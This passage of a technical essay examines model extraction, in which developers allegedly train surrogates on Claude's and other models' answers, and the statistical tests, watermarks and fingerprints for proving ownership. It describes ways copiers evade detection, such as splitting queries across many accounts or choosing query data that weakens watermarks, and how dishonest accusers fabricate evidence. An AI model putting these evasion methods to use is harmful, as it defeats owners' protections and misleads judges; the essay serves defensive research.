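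The timing supports that caution. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so these campaigns overlap with only the last few months in which the gap was shrinking. Earlier, undetected copying may have contributed, but the exchanges Anthropic counted in 2026 can't explain why the gap had nearly closed a year before.

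More recent models are harder to judge. SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163. The Stack reports that eight researchers from seven institutions suggested Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models. They also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Even if they are right, K3's score also reflects Moonshot's own pretraining, data and reinforcement learning. Measuring how much Claude contributed would require training a second K3 without Claude's answers as a control. Only Moonshot could run that comparison, and it would be expensive even at a smaller scale.

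### The size of the alleged copies

Model capacity probably did not limit these laboratories. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (37 billion in V3 and 32 billion in K2). Even counting only these active parameters, each model has more than twice as many as the largest surrogate in the GPT-5-Chat experiment. At its release, Kimi K3 was reportedly the largest model with openly available weights.

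Small students' difficulty with long reasoning traces, one form of the capacity gap, mostly affected models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. A shortage of computing power is a more likely constraint. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from another American think tank, says export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage. A developer in that position can own a very large model and still struggle to find the computing power for the reinforcement learning that would produce good reasoning examples. Buying answers from a stronger model saves that computation.

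Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's parameter count, so these cases can't show how much smaller a surrogate can be than the model it copies. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen models, which come in many sizes, might help, but Anthropic says only that Claude's answers were used to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, without specifying which sizes.

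## What a proof of ownership has to show

Because account records rarely settle whether a model learned from a victim's answers, an owner also needs a way to test the suspect model itself. Ownership verification is a statistical test between two hypotheses:

H₀: the suspect model is independent of the victim.

H₁: someone trained the suspect model on the victim's answers.

A dispute has three parties. The owner presents the evidence, the suspect is the developer of the model under test, and the judge runs the test and decides. The judge could be a court, an arbitrator or a platform that hosts models.

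The judge can mistake an independent model for a copy (a false positive) or fail to recognize a copy (a false negative). Requiring stronger evidence makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. An innocent developer can lose a product because of a false positive, so a test that is right most of the time isn't good enough to support an accusation.

### Similarity, derivation and ownership

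Similarity describes how two models behave, derivation describes how one of them was made, and ownership is a legal right. A test can measure only some kind of similarity, so the judge has to infer derivation from it, and the owner must separately show that the victim model is theirs. *Stemma* (2026), a test for language models, treats two models as related only if they are the same model or derivation links them, however similar their architecture, training or performance.

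Two classifiers trained separately on the same public photographs will agree on most pictures and share some mistakes, even though neither was copied from the other. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined a method that looks for traces of the owner's private training data in the suspect model. The method wrongly flagged independent models even when their training data came from the same distribution as the owner's without overlapping it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that independently trained language models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. If so, no threshold on overall similarity can separate all derived models from independent ones.

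The case is harder still when two models are students of the same teacher. Each inherits some of the teacher's peculiar mistakes, so they resemble each other in ways that shared data wouldn't explain. The owner of one student can't prove copying from this resemblance alone, because a shared origin explains it equally well. The judge would need to compare the suspect model with other students of the same teacher.

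A copy of a copy derives from the original, but the evidence of this weakens with each generation. If a surrogate keeps 60% of the victim's distinctive answers and a second surrogate, trained on the first, keeps 60% of those, only 36% remain. Whoever made the second copy may never have queried the original or known where the answers came from.

A surrogate trained on answers from several victims derives partly from each. A sensitive test might reject independence for all of them, but the judge couldn't tell from its p-values how much each victim contributed. A weaker test might find nothing, because the other victims' ordinary answers dilute any one victim's odd ones.

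How a test defines "independent" therefore matters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs. The paper defines models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if one model learned from the other's outputs. The test is suited to detecting a stolen or fine-tuned weight file, but a surrogate made by extraction would correctly pass as independent under this definition.

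Control models help to separate derivation from ordinary resemblance. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measure how often a suspect model picks the same next token as its alleged parent, then test whether it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any control model. Across two collections totalling over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs they flagged were real derivations, and they found 80% to 90% of all real derivations. The derived models were mostly fine-tuned versions of their parents, which keep much of the parent's weights.

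A small p-value in this test is evidence only of similarity. Suppose a suspect model agrees with the alleged parent on 52% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is about 0.19. With 100,000 prompts and the same percentages, it is below 10⁻¹⁸. The extra prompts make it nearly certain that the two-point difference is real, but a difference in training data could still explain it just as well. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a bound on errors from such causes and can only measure them in experiments.

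### A test with 100 secret inputs

Many schemes use a trigger set, a list of secret inputs for which the owner's model gives unusual answers. Say an owner has 100 such pictures for a ten-class model, and the suspect model gives the unusual answer on 42 of them. Assume that an independent model would do so 10% of the time, separately for each picture. The p-value is the probability that an independent model would match at least 42:

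p = Σ C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 42 to 100

This is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, which looks conclusive. However, it depends heavily on the two assumptions.

Independent models might match 25% of the time instead, for example because many of the pictures look a little like the class the owner chose. The triggers might also be correlated. Suppose the 100 pictures are 50 originals, each in two nearly identical versions, and a model always matches on both or neither. The 42 matches then count as only 21 successes in 50 trials. The last column shows how many false accusations to expect if the owner screens 1,000 independent models and accuses every one with at least 42 matches.

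| Chance agreement | Triggers | p-value | False accusations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 separate | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | practically 0 |
| 10% | 50 pairs | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | practically 0 |
| 25% | 100 separate | 0.00015 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 50 pairs | 0.0063 | 6.3 |

The same 42 matches can thus be overwhelming evidence or a result that turns up six times in a large search. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 1,000 suspects below 5%, the owner can require a p-value below 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.00005. With 25% agreement and separate triggers, that takes at least 44 matches, so 42 would fall just short.

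The p-value is also not the probability that the suspect is innocent. Suppose one of the 1,000 developers is a copier, and a test catches 95% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of independent models. The test will flag about ten innocent developers and probably the copier, so a flagged developer has only about a 9% chance of being guilty. Establishing guilt therefore requires other evidence, such as account records.

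A more serious problem is that independent models don't all match the triggers at the same rate. Suppose 99% of them match 10% of the triggers, and the remaining 1%, trained on data unusually like the owner's, match 40%. The average is only 10.3%, but about 0.4% of all independent models would match at least 42 triggers. Using the average in the binomial formula would understate the false-positive rate by a factor of more than a trillion.

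A judge can avoid the formula by training independent models and ranking the suspect model among them. With m such models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). Reaching a threshold of 0.05 therefore takes 19 models, but reaching the stricter threshold for 1,000 suspects would take 19,999.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way around this for owners who trained on randomly shuffled data. Language models tend to retain later training examples better, so they check whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts that came later in the owner's training run. If the suspect was trained independently, even on the same texts, its probabilities would not depend on the owner's order. Because that order was random, the test gives an exact p-value whatever data the suspect used. The test was highly sensitive to fine-tuned copies of the owner's weights, but those experiments don't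 establish that it would detect a surrogate trained only on answers.

Where no exact p-value exists, the judge has to choose a threshold. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare thresholds set at the highest score among independent models, the lowest score among known copies, and an average over both groups. For one watermark on CIFAR-10, these were 10%, 48% and 29%, respectively. A suspect model with 42 matches out of 100 would count as a copy under the first and third thresholds but as independent under the second.

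### CREDIT's certified test

In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first certified ownership verification against model extraction. "Certified" means that a theorem limits both kinds of error. They measure the similarity of two models by the mutual information between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for an input shortly before its final answer. Mutual information is zero if one model's embeddings reveal nothing about the other's, and it grows as they reveal more. The two models may have different architectures.

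The owner first adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the victim's embeddings. The noise limits how much any other model's embeddings can reveal about them. This limit is

β = Δ²n / (2σ²)

where Δ is the largest distance between two of the victim's embeddings and n is the number of inputs. The judge then estimates the mutual information on a verification set of v inputs and calls the suspect model a surrogate if the estimate exceeds the threshold

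τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ / (η·d·v))]

Here Q is the copier's assumed query budget, d is the number of values in an embedding, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. A copier with more queries should make a closer copy, so the threshold rises with Q. The formula does not measure how similar independent models usually are.

The guarantee bounds the two error probabilities:

P(false positive) ≤ exp(−2v(τ − μ_ind)² / C²)

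P(false negative) ≤ exp(−2v(μ_sur − τ)² / C²)

μ_ind and μ_sur are the expected estimates for an independent model and a surrogate, and C = 2(2k + 1)·ln v, where k is a setting of the estimator. Both bounds shrink as the judge uses more inputs.

The bounds are very weak when calculated with the paper's own numbers. Shen and colleagues use 1,000 inputs and report a mutual information of about 0.05 for an independent model and 2.29 for a surrogate. With a threshold halfway between these values and k = 3, the smallest value they tried, the bounds guarantee only that each error probability is below about 76%. Guaranteeing that both are below 1% would take roughly 40,000 inputs, four times as many as in CIFAR-10's test set.

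The measured results were much better than the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, every surrogate scored higher than every independent model for all four victim architectures, whereas older methods often did little better than guessing. The noise lowered a ResNet-50 victim's accuracy from 95.7% to 94.7%. Attempts to make a surrogate look less like the victim, which lowered its accuracy by up to 10%, barely reduced the mutual information.

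But the theorem assumes what is hardest to show, that an independent model's expected score lies below the threshold and a surrogate's lies above it. The paper defines an independent model as one trained from scratch on unrelated data, which excludes a competitor's model trained on the same public photographs. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for graph models.

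Arithmetic suggests that such a competitor could score high. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of CIFAR-10 images must agree on at least 90% of them, so their predicted classes share at least about 1.76 units of mutual information. The models compute those classes from their embeddings, so the embeddings must share at least as much. That is far above the 0.05 reported for an independent model and not far below the surrogate's 2.29. Either that independent model wasn't an accurate classifier of the same ten classes, or the estimator greatly understates mutual information. Either way, a judge would want to see results for accurate competitors trained on the same data before relying on the threshold.

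The judge also needs the suspect model's embeddings. A developer whose service returns only labels or text would have to hand them over, voluntarily or under a court order.

### When the accuser is dishonest

So far we have assumed an honest owner, whose accusation could be wrong only by chance. Liu and colleagues consider an accuser who wants to win a claim against a model that is not a copy. They found that most schemes had been designed to guard only against a dishonest suspect.

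In a typical scheme, the judge checks that the suspect model gives the registered answers on the trigger set. A match is evidence of copying only if independent models would answer differently. But independently trained models share many weaknesses, which is why adversarial examples made for one often fool another. If the accuser departs from the prescribed way of choosing triggers, the registered answers can be ones that many unrelated models would give, and the judge, who sees only the match, can't tell whether it came from copying.

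Liu and colleagues surveyed 11 watermarks and five fingerprints (which use characteristics the victim already has) and concluded that the same weakness affects all 16 schemes. They tested six: the watermarks Adi, EWE, Li (b) and DAWN, the Lukas fingerprint, and dataset inference, which Szyller and colleagues criticised. With the averaged threshold, false claims succeeded against all six on three image collections. The falsely claimed models included the one behind Amazon's commercial Rekognition service.

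The paper says that only Li (b) resisted false claims at the strictest threshold. Its results are slightly more favourable to the schemes, since DAWN also resisted them when the accuser's and suspect's CIFAR-10 models had different architectures and training data. But Li (b) failed on the face pictures used for the Amazon test. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found three existing fingerprinting methods open to false claims, and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist them.

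These attacks assume that the accuser has data from the same distribution as the suspect's training set. This assumption is realistic for models trained on everyday photographs, but false claims may be harder to make against a model trained on rare or private data.

The first remedy is prior registration. The owner deposits a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the model and its triggers, which hides them but prevents the owner from changing them later. This stops an accuser from designing evidence around a model that already exists. It also settles many disputes in which both sides claim the same model. But Liu and colleagues' false claims succeeded even under this rule, because evidence that fits most models will also fit models that don't exist yet. The researchers also knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

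The judge can instead check the triggers by running them on several independent models of its own. If the test also classifies those models as stolen, the triggers are not evidence of theft. An accuser who can query the judge's models repeatedly might learn to find misleading triggers that pass this check, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

A stronger remedy is for the judge to generate the triggers. The judge can do this for a fingerprint after a dispute arises. But the owner has to embed a watermark's triggers before releasing the model, so the judge must take part in every release, including the great majority that never lead to a dispute. The remedy doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser could have manipulated the training data beforehand.

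Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In one experiment, this cut the match rate on a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training also takes three to 30 times as long. A match rate of 32.5% would still exceed the 29% threshold for the Adi watermark, so an innocent developer who trained a model this way could still lose to a false claim.

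Asokan, one of Liu's co-authors, says in the talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* that judge-generated tests are a bottleneck, that the judge's checks are resource-intensive, and that robustness against false accusations "needs improvement". Registration plus a check on independent models seems the most practical minimum remedy, because it requires little of honest owners before a dispute and would expose triggers that match almost any model.

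### What a technical finding establishes in law

A convincing test shows a court only that the suspect model probably derives from the victim model. Whether that derivation was unlawful depends on the country, the contract and how the copier got the victim's outputs. The test's false-positive rate can also affect whether a US federal court admits the result as expert evidence, because the judge may consider the method's known or potential error rate.

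A breach of contract claim is the most direct route. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. The owner has to show that the suspect, or someone acting for it, accepted the terms and broke them. A test on the finished model can't show this, but account records may. A developer who trained on answers bought from a reseller, or on another surrogate's answers, may never have accepted the terms, even if the test proves beyond doubt that the model was derived from the owner's.

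Trade-secret law requires a secret and an improper way of getting it, but not a contract with the copier. Weights on a private server can qualify as a secret, but a copier who trains a surrogate never obtains them. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means. Misrepresentation is, so the use of fraudulent accounts could matter more than the distillation itself.

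*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) is a partial precedent. A company had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website, and a US appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation of the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's owner could make a similar argument about millions of the model's answers. But the analogy with a copied database is imperfect, because a surrogate only approximates the model's behaviour.

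Copyright is a weaker basis for a claim because it protects expression, not function, and a surrogate imitates the model's function with its own weights. The model's answers may have no protection in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as the author of the output. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in the outputs to the customer, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to sue over them.

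In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal court in Delaware sided with the owner, holding that Ross's use of Westlaw's legal summaries to train a competing search tool was not fair use. Ross appealed. Westlaw's human editors had written the summaries, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats training on another model's output.

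## Watermarks and fingerprints in stolen classifiers

The owner of an image classifier can prepare for a dispute over ownership by training a watermark into the model before release. If the model is already in use, the owner can look for a fingerprint instead. The copier trains a surrogate on the victim model's answers to queries, so either signal can reach the surrogate only through those answers. The surrogate may also have a quite different design from the victim model.

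### Trigger sets and spare capacity

Adi and colleagues described the classic trigger-set watermark in 2018. The owner takes about 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the task, gives each a random label, and adds them to the training data. A classifier of animals and vehicles then learns to label one swirl of colour "truck" and another "frog". A model trained independently would match these labels only by chance.

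Learning such oddities uses little of a network's capacity. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) explain in *DAWN* that networks have far more parameters than their main task requires and can fit arbitrary labels. One hundred labels drawn from ten classes contain about 332 bits of information (100 × log₂ 10), which is negligible beside the 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put this watermark into a CIFAR-10 classifier, which then gave the chosen label to every trigger and lost less than half a point of accuracy.

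A copy often lacks the watermark because the triggers are nearly unrelated to the main task. Suppose a victim computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂, ordinary inputs always have x₂ = 0, and the trigger is (0, 1). Ordinary queries reveal the first weight but contain no information about the second, so the copy's second weight keeps its initial value. If ordinary inputs overlap slightly with the trigger, they reveal the second weight too. For example, queries at (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4) return 4 and 5, which is enough to work out that the second weight is 5.

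In real networks, this separation can be partial. Yang and colleagues mapped the activity inside a classifier and found that the abstract pictures used as triggers activated different neurons from ordinary pictures. Yet copies made by the *Knockoff Nets* method still matched 43.8% of the triggers with soft labels and 25.2% with hard labels, compared with 9.7% for an unmarked model. On CIFAR-100, no copy matched more than 3%.

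A lack of capacity in the surrogate doesn't explain the loss of the watermark. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an older watermark that stamps text onto training images. A ResNet-18 victim matched every trigger, but its ResNet-18 copies matched only 1.2%, although they had the same capacity. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the loss mainly to the difficulty of training a surrogate to replicate the victim. Missing queries and imperfect training could both contribute.

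### Entangled watermarks

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed entangled watermarks, which push the triggers and the main task to share neurons. Their triggers are pictures from one class with a small patch added, and the owner labels them as another class, the target. During training, the owner measures how well each layer separates the triggers from genuine pictures of the target class. The measure is the soft nearest neighbour loss:

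S = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln[ Σⱼ exp(−‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖rᵢ − rₖ‖²/T) ]

Here rᵢ is the list of numbers the layer computes for picture i, and T controls how quickly a neighbour's influence falls with distance. The numerator sums over the other pictures in the same group as i (triggers or genuine pictures), and the denominator over all the other pictures. If two triggers lie close together, and two genuine pictures lie close together but far from the triggers, every fraction is nearly 1 and S is nearly 0. If all four are equally far apart, every fraction is 1/3 and S is ln 3, or about 1.10.

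The full training loss is

L = cross-entropy − κ · ΣS

where the sum runs over layers and κ sets the strength of the effect. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by mixing the two groups together. A surrogate that learns the target class from ordinary queries should then also learn part of the response to the triggers.

Later measurements of how well this works on CIFAR-10 vary widely. Copies matched 13% of the triggers in Yang and colleagues' soft-label test, 15% in Mei and colleagues', 40% in *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), and over 99% in *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues' victim model had itself barely learned the watermark, matching 19% of the triggers, but Mei and colleagues' victim model matched all of them. The networks, queries and training settings all differed, so an owner can't assume that a published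 success rate will hold for their own model.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a measure of entanglement. At every layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the average representation of the triggers and that of ordinary inputs, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is the lowest value across the layers, because they reason that a single layer that separates the two groups can block the transfer. In tests on seven kinds of watermark and backdoor, the share of triggers that copies matched fell sharply when the score was below 0.3. But one variant of their own watermark scored only 0.04, and a copy still matched 69% of its triggers.

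### Wrong answers for every client

DAWN avoids the transfer problem by using the copier's own queries as triggers. The owner does not change the model, but the service returns wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of each client's queries. A surrogate trained on the answers learns the wrong ones too.

To decide which answers to change, the service feeds each input and a secret key into a cryptographic hash function, which returns 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key. The service reads the first 128 bits as a number and alters the answer if that number is below r · 2¹²⁸, where r is the fraction of answers it chooses to alter. The other 128 bits determine how to shuffle the highest class probabilities. The same input always gets the same answer, whichever client sends it, so a copier can't find the altered answers by sending an input twice.

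With r at 0.5%, a copier who sends 45,000 queries gets about 225 wrong answers. On a ten-class task, those answers contain at most about 750 bits, so even a surrogate much smaller than the victim has room to memorise them. This watermark uses the surrogate's spare capacity, whereas Adi's uses the victim's. Szyller and colleagues assumed that a surrogate needs at least the victim's capacity to succeed. The evidence on surrogate size doesn't support that assumption, but their scheme hardly depends on it.

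This protection also gives honest customers wrong answers, because the service can't tell them from copiers. About one answer in 200 is deliberately wrong, which may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for grading retina scans. Szyller and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 0.03% to 0.5%.

Xu and colleagues found that surrogates usually matched a little under half of DAWN's triggers. That is about the most they could have matched, because the study assumed that half of all queries came from honest customers and the surrogates were trained only on the copier's half. Xu and colleagues object that the share will shrink as a service gains customers. But Szyller and colleagues designed the watermark to identify the client, and an owner who checks each client's triggers separately avoids this problem. A copier who splits the queries among many accounts is a bigger problem.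 If 100 accounts share the 45,000 queries, each has only two or three triggers, and the owner has to work out which accounts belong together.

### Triggers closer to the main task

Recent watermarks are designed to make the triggers harder to separate from the main task. In DeepTracer, the owner shrinks pictures from four classes, tiles them into one image, and labels it with the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability. Each quarter of the image therefore contains features that the classifier needs for its main task. An extra term in the training loss pulls the triggers towards genuine pictures of the target class. The owner tests the triggers on a practice copy and keeps those that work on both the victim and the copy but fail on an unmarked model.

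In a *Knockoff Nets* attack on CIFAR-10, copies matched 98.8% of these triggers with soft labels and 74.7% with hard labels. Most of the improvement came from the tiled pictures. Copies matched 82.3% without the extra loss term, and adding it raised this to 94.6% before any selection of triggers.

Class-feature watermarks, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, use unfamiliar objects instead of altered pictures. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes absent from CIFAR-10 and gives them all the same label. Further training increases their overlap with ordinary pictures and keeps their representations close to one another. In tests on images, text and speech, surrogates gave the expected answers on 81% to 97% of the watermark inputs, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. An answer counted as expected if it was either the assigned label or a second class to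 which the inputs tend to move when someone modifies the model. Accepting two answers makes the test more sensitive but gives an independent model more ways to match by chance.

Mei and colleagues instead rehearse the theft while they train the victim. Let θ_V be the victim's weights and θ_S those of a simulated surrogate. The surrogate first takes a small step towards the victim's answers on ordinary pictures:

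θ_S′ = θ_S − λ · ∇L_copy(θ_S, θ_V)

L_copy measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the step. The new weights θ_S′ depend on θ_V, because the surrogate learned from the victim's answers. The owner can therefore calculate how a small change to the victim would have altered the surrogate's performance on the triggers, and adjusts the victim accordingly:

θ_V ← θ_V − μ · [∇L_trigger(θ_S′) + α · ∇L_task(θ_V)]

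Both gradients are with respect to the victim's weights. The first term changes the victim's ordinary answers so that a model trained on them learns the watermark better, and the second preserves the victim's accuracy. The two steps alternate for a few passes through the data.

The default triggers for CIFAR-10 were 500 pictures of trucks with a faint pattern added and the label "frog". Surrogates matched 99.9% of them with soft labels and 97.6% with hard labels. Two other kinds of trigger also survived with a rehearsal but mostly disappeared without one, so the training mattered more than the triggers in these tests. However, the simulated surrogate had the victim's architecture and training data, so it is important to check surrogates that don't.

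### Hard labels as a narrow channel

Watermarks usually transfer less well to surrogates trained on hard labels, which omit class probabilities. Xu and colleagues explain this with information theory. In their account, a watermarked model slightly raises the probability of the target class for any input that resembles a trigger. The probabilities returned for ordinary queries show how the target's probability rises with similarity to a trigger, so a copier never has to send one.

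They estimate how much information transmitting the watermark takes on CIFAR-10. A similarity score rounded to two decimals contains about 4.98 bits. Probabilities rounded to two decimals can carry about 11.74 bits per answer, enough for both the score and the class, which takes 3.3 bits. A hard label can carry only 3.3 bits, so they conclude that it can't transmit the watermark reliably.

The comparison explains the direction of the effect but doesn't establish a limit. The 4.98 bits depend on the rounding, and the same calculation gives about 1.7 bits if similarity is rounded to one decimal. A copier also sends thousands of queries, so the watermark doesn't have to fit into a single answer. The rehearsed watermark reached 97.6% through hard labels on the same ten classes. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, on 200 bird species, an earlier watermark called MEA-Defender did better with hard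 labels (97.6%) than with full probabilities (69.4%). They think the victim had mislabelled many of the copier's queries by treating them as triggers.

Their own method, Neural Honeytrace, spreads the signal over many answers. It needs no retraining. For each query, the service computes a similarity s between 0 and 1 to a stored set of triggers, then mixes the model's logits with those of the target class:

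new logits = (1 − s^α) · original logits + s^α · target logits

It also replaces the answer outright with probability s^β. The exponents α and β, both above 1, keep the changes small for inputs that barely resemble a trigger. A single hard label reveals little, but across thousands of queries the target class appears more often for inputs that resemble the triggers.

On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on hard labels matched 47.8% of the triggers, compared with 40.8% for MEA-Defender and 8.9% for entangled watermarks. The watermark can also make surrogates less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a soft-label surrogate reached only 47.0% accuracy, while surrogates of victims with other watermarks reached 65% to 67%. An owner may welcome a worse copy, but the copier's queries were everyday photographs, so an honest customer who sends similar ones would presumably also get worse answers.

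### How the surrogate's architecture affects the signal

Yang and colleagues used five surrogate designs to copy the same CIFAR-10 victim, a small seven-layer network in the style of VGG. They queried the victim with CIFAR-10 images and received soft labels.

| Surrogate | Layers | Accuracy | Triggers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like (same as victim) | 7 | 83.49% | 83.45% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 83.26% | 71.45% |
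| VGG16 | 16 | 82.08% | 58.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 81.16% | 51.65% |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 83.30% | 42.30% |

The surrogates were almost equally accurate, so poorer copying alone doesn't explain the weaker signal. Yang and colleagues observe that the signal falls as the number of layers rises. But the victim was the shallowest network in the test, so the deeper surrogates were also the least like it. Copying a deep victim with shallow surrogates would help show whether depth or dissimilarity weakens the signal. Parameter count doesn't fit the pattern, since the standard AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet-18 or DenseNet-161. AlexNet may also have had a small advantage, because the owner had used an AlexNet practice copy to select the triggers.

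All five surrogates stayed well above the 20% threshold at which Yang and colleagues call a model stolen. A weaker signal mainly means that the judge needs more triggers. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the number of triggers needed is proportional to 1/d², where d is the share of triggers matched. For a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a false-negative rate of 1%, the formula gives about 110 triggers for the surrogate with the victim's architecture and 430 for DenseNet-161.

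The copier's choice of queries had a larger effect. A DenseNet-161 surrogate matched 99.7% of the triggers, instead of 42.3%, when it learned from TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 200 classes. For a surrogate with the victim's architecture, the match rate rose from 83.5% to 99.9%. Neural Honeytrace showed a similar pattern, with rates of 29.2% for CIFAR-10 queries and 65.0% for TinyImageNet queries, although by design it weakens the signal when the victim is very confident.

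Mei and colleagues saw a slight effect in the same direction and suggest that learning the main task partly offsets the watermark on familiar pictures. In both the DeepTracer and Neural Honeytrace tests, the copier with data like the victim's got a more accurate surrogate with a weaker watermark. The copier who makes the most accurate surrogate may therefore be the hardest to catch.

The effect of architecture looks different with the rehearsed watermark. Mei and colleagues used one ResNet-18 victim, and one MobileViT-s victim trained on TinyImageNet. MobileViT-s combines convolutions with a transformer, the design behind most language models. ViT-s is a pure transformer, and WRN-16-4 is a wide, fairly shallow relative of ResNet. All the surrogates learned from soft labels.

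| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim: accuracy | Triggers matched | MobileViT-s victim: accuracy | Triggers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.9% | 99.9% | 53.5% | 96.6% |
| WRN-16-4 | 89.0% | 100.0% | 51.5% | 89.9% |
| MobileViT-s | 83.0% | 85.2% | 48.5% | 93.9% |
| ViT-s | 70.8% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 86.1% |

The best match for the MobileViT-s victim was a ResNet-18, so similarity to the victim doesn't explain these results. The signal was weakest in ViT-s, which was also the least accurate surrogate of both victims. Transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks, so these surrogates may have learned less overall. A smaller surrogate doesn't necessarily lose the watermark. WRN-16-4 has only about a quarter as many parameters as ResNet-18, yet it matched nearly every trigger of the ResNet-18 victim.

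Two other studies add little. Xiao and colleagues report that class-feature watermarks varied little when they paired ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG19 as victim and surrogate. Xu and colleagues list success rates of 44% to 81% for mismatched pairs, supposedly on CIFAR-10, but the surrogates are far less accurate than in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. Those numbers also don't fit their claim that changing the architecture reduces accuracy only slightly, so the comparison is hard to use.

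None of these tests varies the surrogate's size alone. In them, changing the architecture halved the signal under some conditions and made almost no difference under others.

A watermark designed to spread to copies can also survive a second round of copying without weakening. Yang and colleagues made a ResNet-18 copy of their victim model, then an AlexNet copy of that copy. The first matched 98.1% of the triggers and the second 98.8%.

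### Conferrable adversarial examples

To make a fingerprint, the owner must find a behaviour that copies share with the victim but independent models don't. Ordinary adversarial examples are poor candidates because they often fool independent models too. In 2021, Lukas and colleagues proposed searching for adversarial examples that fool the victim and its copies but not independent models, which they called conferrable adversarial examples.

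The owner trains a group of surrogates on the victim's answers and a group of independent models on true labels. For a candidate input, let s be the share of surrogates that give the same wrong answer as the victim, and r the share of independent models that do. The score is

conferrability = s · (1 − r)

An input that fools 90% of the surrogates scores 0.81 if it also fools 10% of the independent models, but only 0.18 if it fools 80% of them. The owner adjusts inputs to raise this score and keeps the ones that score highest. To test a suspect model, the judge measures how often it gives the same wrong answers as the victim on these inputs and compares that share with a threshold.

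In Lukas and colleagues' experiments, this separated surrogates from independent models perfectly. But the score depends on the models the owner trained. If they all share one architecture, the search may select mistakes typical of that architecture. An independent model with the same architecture could then make those mistakes too, while a surrogate with an unusual architecture might not. In the experiments described earlier, false claims also succeeded against this fingerprint when a dishonest accuser chose the inputs. Zhu and colleagues describe fingerprints in general as prone to false alarms.

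### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues (2021) looked for traces of the owner's private training data. A classifier's training examples usually lie further from its decision boundaries than new examples of the same kind. A surrogate trained on the victim's outputs can inherit some of this extra margin, even if the copier never sees the private data.

If the judge can only query the suspect model, the test starts from a picture and adds more and more noise in a random direction until the predicted class changes. This distance estimates the margin in that direction. Repeating this in many directions gives a list of distances for each picture. The owner trains a small model on lists from the victim to tell private training pictures from unseen ones, then applies it to lists from the suspect. A t-test checks whether the private pictures score higher on average.

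If 50 private pictures average 1.8 and 50 unseen ones average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 · √(2/50) = 0.1. That gives a t of 3 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. Maini and colleagues reported that 50 private examples were enough to claim theft with over 99% confidence.

The calculation shows only that the two groups differ. If the private pictures are clearer than the unseen ones, any good classifier will give them larger margins. The test has wrongly flagged independent models trained on similar data. A model trained lawfully on the same data would probably be flagged too, because the test detects use of the data rather than copying of the model. The test is therefore a poor choice for classifiers trained mostly on public photographs.

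### Accuracy, signal strength and false alarms

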